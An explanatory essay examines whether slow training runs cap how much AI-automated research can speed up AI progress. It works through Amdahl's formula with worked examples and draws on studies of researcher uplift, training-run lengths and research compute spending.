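# Amdahl's law and the speed of automated AI research: do slow training runs cap the gains from fast loops?

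## Fast and slow loops in AI research, and what Amdahl's law says

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering that when only some steps of a job get faster, the whole job still takes at least as long as the unchanged steps. It matters for AI research because AI companies now hand a growing share of that research to their own models. Much of the work runs in quick cycles of changing something, testing it and revising, and AI can make those cycles quicker still. But a new large model also needs a training run, a computation that can occupy a thousand chips or more for weeks or months, and faster coding does not by itself shorten that run. Training runs may therefore limit how much automated research can accelerate.

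In November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Technical primer* that AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The pace matters because more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI, and this loop could move too fast for people to measure what models can do, assess the risks and build safeguards. Abilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would also arrive sooner.

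Experts disagree about how fast the loop will turn. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Among participants with strong views, some expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. According to the report, the rapid scenario requires that no persistent bottleneck emerges. The training run is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck.

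### How a large model gets better

A large language model is a neural network whose abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most companies keep their training methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the final models, so Olmo 3 is a good example of the stages of training.

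Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. The network is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its larger model, which has 32 billion weights. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very good at following instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. The Olmo developers trained their base model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly.

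Developers can also improve a finished model without altering its weights, by changing its scaffolding (the prompts, tools and control code around it). A model that fails at a long programming task may succeed once it can run its own tests or keep notes in a file. Before committing to anything expensive, developers run small experiments, usually on much smaller models, to find out which ideas are worth trying at full scale.

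| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | One round takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding change | A finished model; new prompts, tools or control code | The same model, better at some tasks | Hours to a day or so |
| Small experiment | An idea; a small model to try it on | Evidence on whether the idea works | Hours to days, occasionally weeks |
| Post-training | A base model; example answers and problems with checkable solutions | A model that follows instructions and reasons better | Days to weeks |
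| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of text; a settled recipe; a large cluster of chips | A new base model | Weeks to months |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and the published ones for the quick rows come from academic groups with modest hardware. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), self-improvement runs for AI agents took roughly 8 to 30 hours. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports about an hour and a half for fine-tuning a model with four billion weights. Small experiments can also take long. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), pretraining a model with one billion weights took 15 days, though on a single machine with eight chips. At the slow end, Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days to pretrain a model with 32 billion weights and nine days to post-train it, and that model is small compared with the largest ones.

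The fast loops of AI research are scaffolding changes and small experiments, which take hours to days and don't involve training the large model. The slow loop is the full cycle of producing a new large model, which takes months. Post-training doesn't fit neatly into either category. It changes the large model's weights, but a company can repeat it on the same base model as often as it likes without redoing pretraining.

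### Loops inside loops

Many rounds of a fast loop happen within one round of the slow loop, and their results decide what goes into the slow round. The Olmo developers worked out their recipe on models of seven billion weights or fewer before applying it to the large one. To make choices about pretraining data, they used test models of at most a billion weights. Models that small often do no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so the developers had to build a set of measurements that could detect differences at that size. Post-training also had inner rounds, in which they trained with four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) side by side and evaluated the results before moving on.

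If an experiment takes one day, a team can run 47 of them in sequence during a 47-day pretraining run, and more in parallel if it has spare chips. If AI makes each experiment ten times faster, the team can run 470 in sequence and presumably learn a good deal more, but the pretraining run still takes 47 days.

The team's findings also reach the large model by different routes. A better prompt or tool helps the same afternoon, while a better architecture or mix of pretraining data can't help until the next pretraining run. The newsletter Turing Post similarly distinguishes today's "self-improving" agents, which mostly improve their prompts, tools, memory and code, from true recursive self-improvement, which would improve the process that builds the next model. Once the slow loop produces a stronger model, researchers use it in their fast loops, often before the public can.

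Inside these loops, AI takes over work that people used to do, which Toner and colleagues divide into the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results, allocating computing power) and those of research engineers (writing code, watching for crashes, fixing bugs, building datasets and practice environments). In mid-2025 AI helped mostly with engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, and an employee of a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning. By November 2026, AISI reported that in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. But a research cycle also includes a lot of waiting for chips to finish a computation, and a better researcher, human or artificial,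 still has to wait.

### Amdahl's argument and the formula

At a conference in April 1967, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that work that can't be divided among processors would limit the gains from parallel machines. Many of his colleagues believed that the future lay in connecting large numbers of processors, and he thought they were ignoring this work. Amdahl (1967) called it "data management housekeeping" and estimated that it made up 40% of the instructions computers executed, a share that had barely changed in ten years. He thought engineers might halve it on a machine built for a single purpose, but considered a threefold reduction highly improbable. Because housekeeping seemed sequential, it alone would limit parallel machines to five to seven times the sequential processing rate. Effort spent on parallel speed would therefore be wasted unless sequential speed rose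 nearly as much.

The 1967 paper has no equations in it, as the editors of a 2007 reprint pointed out. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name came later:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part gets, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If the original job takes one unit of time, the improved part's time falls from f to f/s, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is the sum of f/s and 1 − f, and S is the old total, 1, divided by the new total.

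If a dinner needs half an hour of chopping and half an hour in the oven, a machine that chops a million times faster cuts the chopping to about two thousandths of a second. Dinner then takes half an hour instead of an hour, a speedup of 2, and an even faster machine would save almost no more time. A machine that chops only ten times faster gets most of the benefit, because dinner then takes 33 minutes, a speedup of 1.8.

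As s grows without limit, the term f/s vanishes and S approaches 1/(1 − f). This limit is the cap, the largest overall speedup possible even if the fast part takes no time. The quantity 1 − f is the serial share, the fraction of the original time spent on steps that do not get faster and that the other steps must wait for. A serial share of 20% gives a cap of 5, and one of 10% gives a cap of 10. The formula roughly reproduces Amdahl's own range. Half of 40% is 20%, which gives a cap of 5, and a third of 40% is about 13%, which gives a cap of 7.5.

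Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, describes Amdahl's law as "ultimately just algebra" on the definition of the serial fraction, which seems fair. People can dispute what belongs in the serial fraction and whether that fraction stays constant, but not the formula itself. Liang's serial step is human judgement. If a fixed fraction of the decisions in a project need a person, better AI agents cannot push the speedup past the limit set by that fraction. The argument about training runs has the same form, but its serial step is a computation.

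The formula also assumes conditions that AI research may not meet. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, stresses that it holds the split between serial and parallel work fixed. Lu contrasts it with Gustafson's law, a later rule under which people with a bigger machine take on a bigger problem, which changes the split. An AI company with faster researchers could likewise change its plans, for instance by training less often or on a smaller scale. The formula also assumes that the slow and fast steps happen one after the other. If the chopping for tomorrow's dinner is done while today's is in the oven, the kitchen makes more dinners than the formula predicts, though each one still needs its half hour of baking. Amdahl did not regard bottlenecks as permanent. He wrote that engineers had cleared one obstacle after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would clear the next.

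### Researcher uplift and overall research speedup

People in this debate use "speedup" for two different quantities. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work, unaided, to match what they produce with AI. Overall research speedup is how many times faster AI capability improves than it would without AI's help. Researcher uplift can be much larger than overall research speedup.

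Uplift is hard to measure because few researchers still work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares two models instead. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach what took eight with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast on this task. The uplift over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also sped up the work. The study covers only a fast loop, since no participant had to wait for a large model to train.

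METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become to produce that doubling.

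In this calculation, capability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms, while the supply of chips grows at its own pace. If each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute, the algorithms' contribution must triple for total growth to double while the chips' contribution stays the same. Cotra allows for other splits and for uncertainty about whether growth would exactly double, and estimates that algorithms would improve two to three times as fast as before.

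Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress on algorithms grows with the square root of each. Researchers must then work four times as fast to double that progress, and nine times as fast to triple it. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the requirement further, to perhaps tenfold. Cotra calls this number very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square-root assumption. It is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report for themselves.

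Tenfold uplift here means that each researcher experiences ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the Manhattan Project would not have produced the atomic bomb in half the time.

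In Cotra's arithmetic, as in Amdahl's, a large gain in one input becomes a modest gain overall. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold uplift makes algorithms improve ten times as fast and a ten-thousandfold uplift makes them improve a hundred times as fast, with no cap on the gains. Under Amdahl's law, the time the training run takes would cap the overall speedup.

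## The argument that the training run caps the speedup

The argument has four premises.

1. Large gains in AI capability come from new large models, and every new large model needs a training run.
2. A training run takes a fixed time, and faster researchers do not shorten it.
3. The stages happen one after another. The run cannot start until researchers have settled on a recipe, and work on the next model cannot start until the run has produced the current one.
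4. Every generation of models brings the same gain in capability, however quickly researchers did the work behind it.

It follows that even if AI did all the other work instantly, capability could improve by at most one generation's gain per training run. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who thinks automated research could go faster than that has to reject a premise.

The research organisation Forethought discussed the argument in a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while hardware stays fixed. In the note, Forethought puts a leading model's training run at about three months and the gap between releases at one to two years. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the run as the main time lag in the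 software loop. But Forethought does not accept that training runs cap the speedup, because it expects better algorithms to shorten them.

On this argument, faster researchers would not shorten a run because training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and each step starts from the weights that the previous step left. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, calls this kind of dependence "serial depth". Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more computing power lets a company run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips would shorten each one. This is good reason to think that a run has some minimum length, but it doesn't show that three months is near that minimum. Trammell also describes training runs as only partly made up of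 computations that have to wait for earlier ones.

### A 15-month example

Suppose a company takes 15 months to produce each generation of its model, with 12 months spent on research in the faster loops, including post-training, and three on the training run. The numbers are invented, though they fit Forethought's estimates. The training run is 20% of the total, so Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 5 times.

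| Speed of the research work | Research work takes | Training run takes | Whole generation takes | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 1 |
| 4 times as fast | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.2 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 3.6 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.12 months | 3 months | 3.12 months | 4.8 |
| Instant | 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 5 |

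The company gets half of the maximum speedup once its researchers work four times as fast, because the research then takes as long as the training run. Going from working ten times as fast to a hundred times as fast saves only about one more month per generation.

AI companies may already be in the middle rows of this table for some of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain that month was somewhat lower. One employee said that models now implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about ten times as fast as before, but people still have to choose the ideas. Neither figure covers all of the 12 months.

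Faster research alone could give a company a large one-off speedup, but not acceleration that keeps going. In the 15-month example, the company can double its pace without shortening the training run if its researchers work 2.7 times as fast. To double it again, they would have to work 16 times as fast as they originally did. A third doubling would require a generation to take less than two months, which is impossible with a three-month run. Forethought reasons in its retraining note that to double the pace of AI progress, a company must double the speed of both research and retraining. That rule is right about continued acceleration but too strict for the first doubling or two.

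The cap of 5 also depends on AI speeding up everything except the run. If it could speed up only half of the 12 months of research, nine months would stay the same and the cap would be 1.7. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) similarly describes a hypothetical chip design project in which engineers spend 20% of their time writing candidate designs. Even if an AI wrote them instantly, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast. Wang doesn't take this as a limit on AI in general, since agents that also help with specification, debugging or checking would speed up a larger share of the project.

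### Waiting at every level

Splitting the example into two stages hides the loops inside the research work. A slightly longer formula brings them out:

T = T_pre + m(T_post + n·t)

Here T is the time a generation takes and T_pre is the length of the pretraining run. The company does m rounds of post-training per generation, each lasting T_post. For each post-training round, it does n rounds of small experiments and scaffolding changes, each lasting t. The formula adds these times, so the order of the stages doesn't matter as long as none overlap.

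Suppose that pretraining takes three months and that the company does three rounds of post-training, each taking half a month. Each round of post-training requires ten fast-loop rounds of 0.35 months (about ten and a half days) each. The ten fast-loop rounds take 3.5 months, so together with the post-training they take four months. Three of these cycles take 12 months, and pretraining brings the total to 15. This is the same company as before, with its 12 months of research divided more finely.

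If AI speeds up only the innermost loop, the cap is lower. Even if t falls to zero, the company still needs three months for pretraining and three times half a month for post-training, which makes 4.5 months. The cap is therefore 15 divided by 4.5, or 3.3, instead of 5. A tenfold speedup of the innermost loop gives an overall speedup of only 2.7.

Each outer level adds its own wait every time it repeats. The innermost loop is the natural one to speed up first because it repeats most often. Cutting one day from each fast round saves 30 days per generation, compared with three days for post-training and one for pretraining. But there are soon no days left to cut from the fast rounds.

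In practice t will not fall to zero either, because small experiments also have to wait for chips. Anthropic reports that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Trammell's serial depth applies to experiments as well as training runs. Suppose 0.1 months (about three days) of each fast round is computation that AI researchers cannot speed up. Over 30 rounds that adds up to three months, as long as the pretraining run, and the cap falls to 2.

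### Less time or smaller gains

Two different claims support the idea that training runs cap progress. The first is that AI shrinks the time the fast stage takes to almost nothing, but the time for the training run remains. The second is that the fast loop saturates, meaning that however much work researchers put in, further rounds on the same trained model eventually add almost nothing and a new training run becomes necessary.

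The arithmetic above limits only how often new models arrive. The company in the example goes from 0.8 generations a year to at most four. The same limit applies to capability only if each generation brings the same gain as before, which assumes that the company uses its faster researchers to finish the same work sooner. With researchers ten times as fast, it could instead keep to 15-month generations and try ten times as many ideas for each model. New models would arrive no more often than before, but each might be a bigger improvement on the last, and Amdahl's formula doesn't limit how much bigger.

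Saturation would close this gap. If G is the most that one generation can yield, progress cannot be faster than G divided by T_pre, even with unlimited research. The intuition, given in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that some of the loops through which AI improves AI, such as redesigning a scaffold, take seconds but cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI better at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but it seems very unlikely to improve without limit while the underlying model stays the same.

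The saturation claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it is plausible for scaffolding. It is harder to defend for small experiments, which teach researchers how to train the next model. Those lessons can accumulate while the current model stays unchanged. For the claim to hold fully, researchers must also run out of useful lessons, or lessons from small models must stop applying to large ones.

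*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways gains could run out. First, suppose training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut its compute use to zero, the total only halves, so training becomes at most twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's law with compute in place of time. Second, a component may already be close to its natural ceiling. If a kernel (a low-level program that runs calculations on a chip) is 50% efficient, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

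Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the part holding it back. They expect the biggest boosts where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller ones in areas such as architecture, where checking takes more. But their mechanism doesn't depend on the training run. Researchers might end a stall by finding a way to work on the part holding progress back without a new model, and training a new model might not be enough to end it. To argue from growth spurts to a cap set by training runs, someone would have to show that only a newly trained model can restart progress.

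The saturation claim also gives a different number from the claim about time. Let g be the gain that a generation brings today. The largest possible speedup is then

(G / g) × (T / T_pre)

In the 15-month example, the second factor is 5. If people already get all the possible gains from each generation, G equals g and the cap is 5, as before. If AI researchers could get twice as much from each generation before the gains ran out, the cap would be 10. Human researchers presumably lack the time to run many useful experiments, so there is no reason to expect G and g to be equal.

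### When the gain per generation grows

Both claims assume that the gain per generation is constant. In its paper on intelligence explosions, Forethought considers what happens when the "generation time", the time needed to go once around a feedback loop, cannot fall below some minimum. Growth then depends on what each loop adds. It becomes linear if each loop adds a fixed amount to capability, and exponential if each adds a fixed proportion. For example, if each model is twice as capable as the last on some measure, producing one every 15 months multiplies capability by about 1.7 a year, while producing one every three months multiplies it by 16.

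Growth could be faster still if more capable models found proportionally larger improvements. Suppose each loop adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability would grow to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over four training runs, which take one year in the example. A minimum generation time does rule out a singularity, in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time, because only finitely many loops fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. But it doesn't cap how much capability can grow in a year unless the gain per run is also limited.

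The choice of scale for measuring the gain also matters. In Forethought's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. But each fixed number of Elo points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so their odds have improved exponentially. "The same gain every generation" could mean steady progress on one scale and explosive progress on another, so anyone defending the saturation claim has to say which scale they mean.

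A more formal result in Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also links the length of the cycle to how fast gains can compound. In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI's research ability comes back after a delay τ as higher research productivity. Meanwhile, further progress gets harder. The strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder is the reproduction number, R. When R is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one cycle to the next, at a rate λ that satisfies

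λ + vσ = vσR·e^(−λτ)

where v is how fast capability is advancing and σ is how quickly progress gets harder as it does. Dividing both sides by vσ turns the left side into λ/(vσ) + 1. If research becomes extremely fast, λ/(vσ) vanishes, which leaves 1 = R·e^(−λτ) and so

λ = ln(R) / τ

The extra improvement grows by a factor of R once per delay, and faster research cannot make it grow faster. If R is 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year with a 15-month delay and about 5 a year with a three-month delay.

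This limit applies only to the growth of a small extra improvement. Capability as a whole can still advance faster in Burtsev's model if baseline research productivity rises. The delay lasts from an improvement until that improvement makes research more productive, so it may include evaluation and deployment as well as training. For a better scaffold, it might be a day. Burtsev uses half a year in the main scenarios as a plausible value, not a measured one. The result does support part of the argument for a cap, because faster research alone cannot make improvements compound arbitrarily fast if they feed back into research only through newly trained models.

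### Assumptions behind the number

The cap of 5 in the 15-month example depends on four assumptions, and evidence about how companies train models could undermine any of them.

- The length of a training run is fixed. If the company could shorten the run to one month, the cap would rise from 5 to 15.
- The number of runs per unit of progress is fixed. If researchers could get two generations' worth of gains from one run, the cap would be 10.
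- The stages do not overlap. If researchers already work on the next model while the current one trains, new models arrive every 12 months instead of every 15. With one run at a time, they still cannot arrive more than once every three months, so the cap relative to the company's real pace is only 4. Several runs in parallel could raise it.
- The amount of work per generation is fixed. If ideas get harder to find and the next generation needs twice as much research, a tenfold faster team achieves a speedup of 2.8 instead of 3.6. If the team instead uses its speed to try more ideas, each generation may bring a larger gain.

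The assumption about overlap is the least realistic. Forethought makes it in its retraining note for simplicity, but acknowledges that companies keep improving their software while a model trains. Wang makes the same point about chip design, where the time a project takes depends on its longest chain of dependent tasks and on who is waiting for what. Faster work may save no time if the results would have to wait for a review or a free machine. An AI research team that finishes its recipe a month early can't start training any sooner if another run is using the chips for that month.

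Reducing the amount of slow work can help more than speeding up the fast work. Wang imagines a chip project that takes 100 units of time: 20 for writing the design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking. Writing the design 20 times as fast reduces the total to 81. If the engineers also reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, and spend four units keeping track of them, the total falls to 32.5, about a third of the original time. These numbers are invented too, but an AI company is in a similar position. Once its research is fast, it has much more to gain from needing fewer training runs than from speeding up the research again.

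## What stays slow once AI does the research work

The cap of 5 in the 15-month example assumes that AI speeds up everything except the training run. A real company has other steps that might stay slow. People check code and decide what to try next, and experiments take chip time however quickly an AI designs them. Any of these steps that stays slow adds to the serial share and lowers the cap.

### Tasks that AI might not speed up

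In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, eventually by a factor of 2,000. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected that Amdahl's law made speedups that large implausible. In his hypothetical example, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

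The figures are invented, and the cap depends heavily on them. If the ten leftover activities took 1% of the work each, the cap would be 10. The cap of 100 also assumes that the other 190 activities take no time. If the 40 in the middle take 0.1% each and go ten times as fast, they still use 0.4% of the original time, and the cap falls to about 71. Newman also allowed that an AI that chose its experiments extremely well might make up for slowness elsewhere, because it would need to run fewer of them.

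Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the later stages of *AI 2027* leave no such activities. The scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat the best people at every research task, including the one AI is worst at, so it would speed up Newman's last ten activities too.

Greenblatt also applied Newman's objection to pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. If someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many different tasks, but the copies could do all of them. Because the objection would apply equally to mathematics, Greenblatt thought it couldn't establish a cap on AI research without some further factor. He agreed that computing power might be that factor and could matter a great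 deal.

In a follow-up, Newman withdrew the objection. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that many other people who help produce a model would keep working at their old speed. Under the broader definition, which includes those people, he no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress once an AI reached the milestone.

But a broader definition makes the milestone harder to reach. An AI that beats people at every research task will presumably take longer to build than one that beats them at most tasks, and until it exists, the tasks AI can't yet do will limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Newman said he might lengthen his timeline for the milestones for this reason.

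He also still had some doubts about inputs that AI can't produce just by working faster, such as computing power, real-world data and human experts' time. Companies hire people to write and check training data, build simulated environments for practice, and devise new tests. A health care model might need doctors to judge its answers. Newman knew of no public account of everything that goes into a new model, and wanted someone to write one. Greenblatt thought that expertise outside machine learning and software hardly ever matters, except for getting data from people, and he expected that need to disappear eventually. Neither had figures for how much time this work takes.

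### Code review and judgement at Anthropic

AI is still much better at some tasks than others in 2026, so Newman's original argument applies to today's companies. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the new code. People couldn't read code as fast as Claude wrote it, so human review became a new bottleneck, which the company explained by Amdahl's law. It had a similar problem outside engineering, where employees using AI came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue.

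Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what would happen if each piece of code needed a fixed amount of work other than coding. If that work originally took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Because the amount of code actually rose eightfold, either AI sped up much of the other work too, or engineers did less of it for each line of code. Some of the extra code was for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

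A company can choose to skip human review, unlike computation. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, all of which engineers had missed. Claude is evidently useful as a second reviewer, but the test doesn't show that it could safely be the only one. How long human review stays in the serial share depends partly on how much risk a company will accept.

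Judgement about what to do next may be harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the answers. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

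The models' judgement is improving, but the researchers' good decisions were still usually better than the models' suggestions. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and made much more progress than two human researchers had, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. People may add little delay if they only need to set a goal at the start, but a loop that has to stop for a person's decision after every experiment would be much slower.

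### How long training runs take

Anthropic expects that if AI took over all of this human work, the pace of AI development would depend entirely on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI found more efficient algorithms. Even if Greenblatt's reply is right, the machine time would remain, because being better than people at every research task doesn't make a chip calculate any faster.

In March 2025, Forethought assumed that a leading training run takes three months. That fits published examples from around then, such as Meta's Llama 3, which took up to 90 days to train. But runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

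There is an economic reason to expect this growth to stop. Suppose a company wants to finish a model by a certain date. A run of length L has to start that much earlier, with worse chips and worse algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

A longer run gains training time but loses by starting earlier. The two effects balance when L = 1/g, and any longer run would produce a worse model by the same date. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation for the money. The combined improvement is 4.05-fold a year, so g is about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile run is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

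On Epoch AI's trend, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Counting back from May 2027, with runs lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, gives a run of about seven and a half months in December 2026. Applying the same growth rate to Forethought's three months gives 5.3 months instead. Both figures are extrapolations, and companies may have used more chips instead of more time. Companies partly choose how long a run lasts, so even an exact measurement would not give the shortest time in which they could train the same model.

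### How often companies train a new base model

The cap also depends on how long a whole model generation takes. Release dates are a poor guide to this, because many new releases are existing base models with more post-training. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 in less than a year, or at least one every two and a half months on average. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI had not fully retrained its base model for any release between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The two new base models therefore came nearly 14 months apart, within the one to two years that Forethought gives for the gap between frontier models.

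This is one gap at one company, and it may not show how often OpenAI does large training runs. Some people have guessed from the models' prices and apparent hardware needs that GPT-5.2 to 5.4 already used a newer base than GPT-5. If so, the true gap was shorter. OpenAI may also have trained large models that it never released. Epoch AI points out that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement, and that some of this time may go on evaluation. If that delay differed between the two models, the gap between their training runs differed from the gap between their releases.

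### The cap these figures give

If the stages are strictly serial, the maximum speedup is the length of a generation divided by the length of its training run. With Forethought's three-month run and 12 to 24 months per generation, the maximum is between 4 and 8 times. If the gap between OpenAI's two base models is used as the length of a generation, the maximum with a three-month run is 4.7 times. Longer runs make the maximum much lower.

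| Length of the training run | 12 months per generation | 14 months per generation | 24 months per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Forethought's estimate, March 2025) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 5.3 months (the same run, lengthened by 1.4 times a year) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 7.5 months (counted back from Epoch AI's projection) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The range of 4 to 8 is therefore less secure than it looks. Run length matters as much as the gap between models, and the two plausible extrapolations to late 2026 would cut the cap by roughly half or more. But the lowest numbers in the table also depend on the least plausible assumptions. If the stages were strictly serial, a company with a run of seven and a half months in a 14-month generation would have its researchers doing nothing useful for more than half the time. Treating the stages as strictly serial makes less sense as runs get longer.

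Other slow steps would lower the cap further. If a 14-month generation included a three-month training run and one month of other work that AI could not speed up, such as human review or evaluation before release, the cap would be 3.5 instead of 4.7. As AI cut the time for everything else toward zero, the generation would shrink toward four months, and that one month's share of it would rise from 7% toward 25%.

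These caps also have different baselines. OpenAI's researchers had AI tools throughout the 14 months before GPT-5.5, so a cap of 4.7 is relative to the pace of that period. If AI had already shortened that generation, the cap relative to research without any AI would be higher. Forethought's range has the same problem to a lesser degree, since AI helped less before March 2025.

### Experiments use most of the research compute

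Final training runs take much of the time in AI research but only a small part of the budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate how much three companies spent on final runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

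For the Chinese companies, total research spending comes from documents they published before going public. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the computation used to train each model, the likely efficiency of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, although that is too low because the total still includes research on them. The basic finding that final runs used less than a quarter of research spending at all three companies doesn't depend on these details.

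Amdahl's formula needs shares of time, and these are shares of spending. The two can differ because a company can use thousands of chips at once, so the caps these shares would give, about 10 for OpenAI and 4.4 for MiniMax, aren't valid. Suppose a company spreads its research compute evenly over the year and uses 10% of the year's total on a single three-month run. The run occupies 40% of the research chips while it lasts, which leaves 60% free for experiments, so research on the next model can continue.

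If about 90% of research compute goes to work other than final runs, much of it experiments, then a shortage of chips may slow research long before the next training run begins. Take a company whose chips are always busy and whose experiments each need a fixed amount of computation. Researchers who work ten times as fast can design ten times as many experiments, but the company can't run any more than before. They would have to choose better experiments or find ones that need less computation, and how much that helps depends on how well research skill can replace computing power. The 15-month example, in which the 12 months of research shrink to nothing, leaves out this limit.

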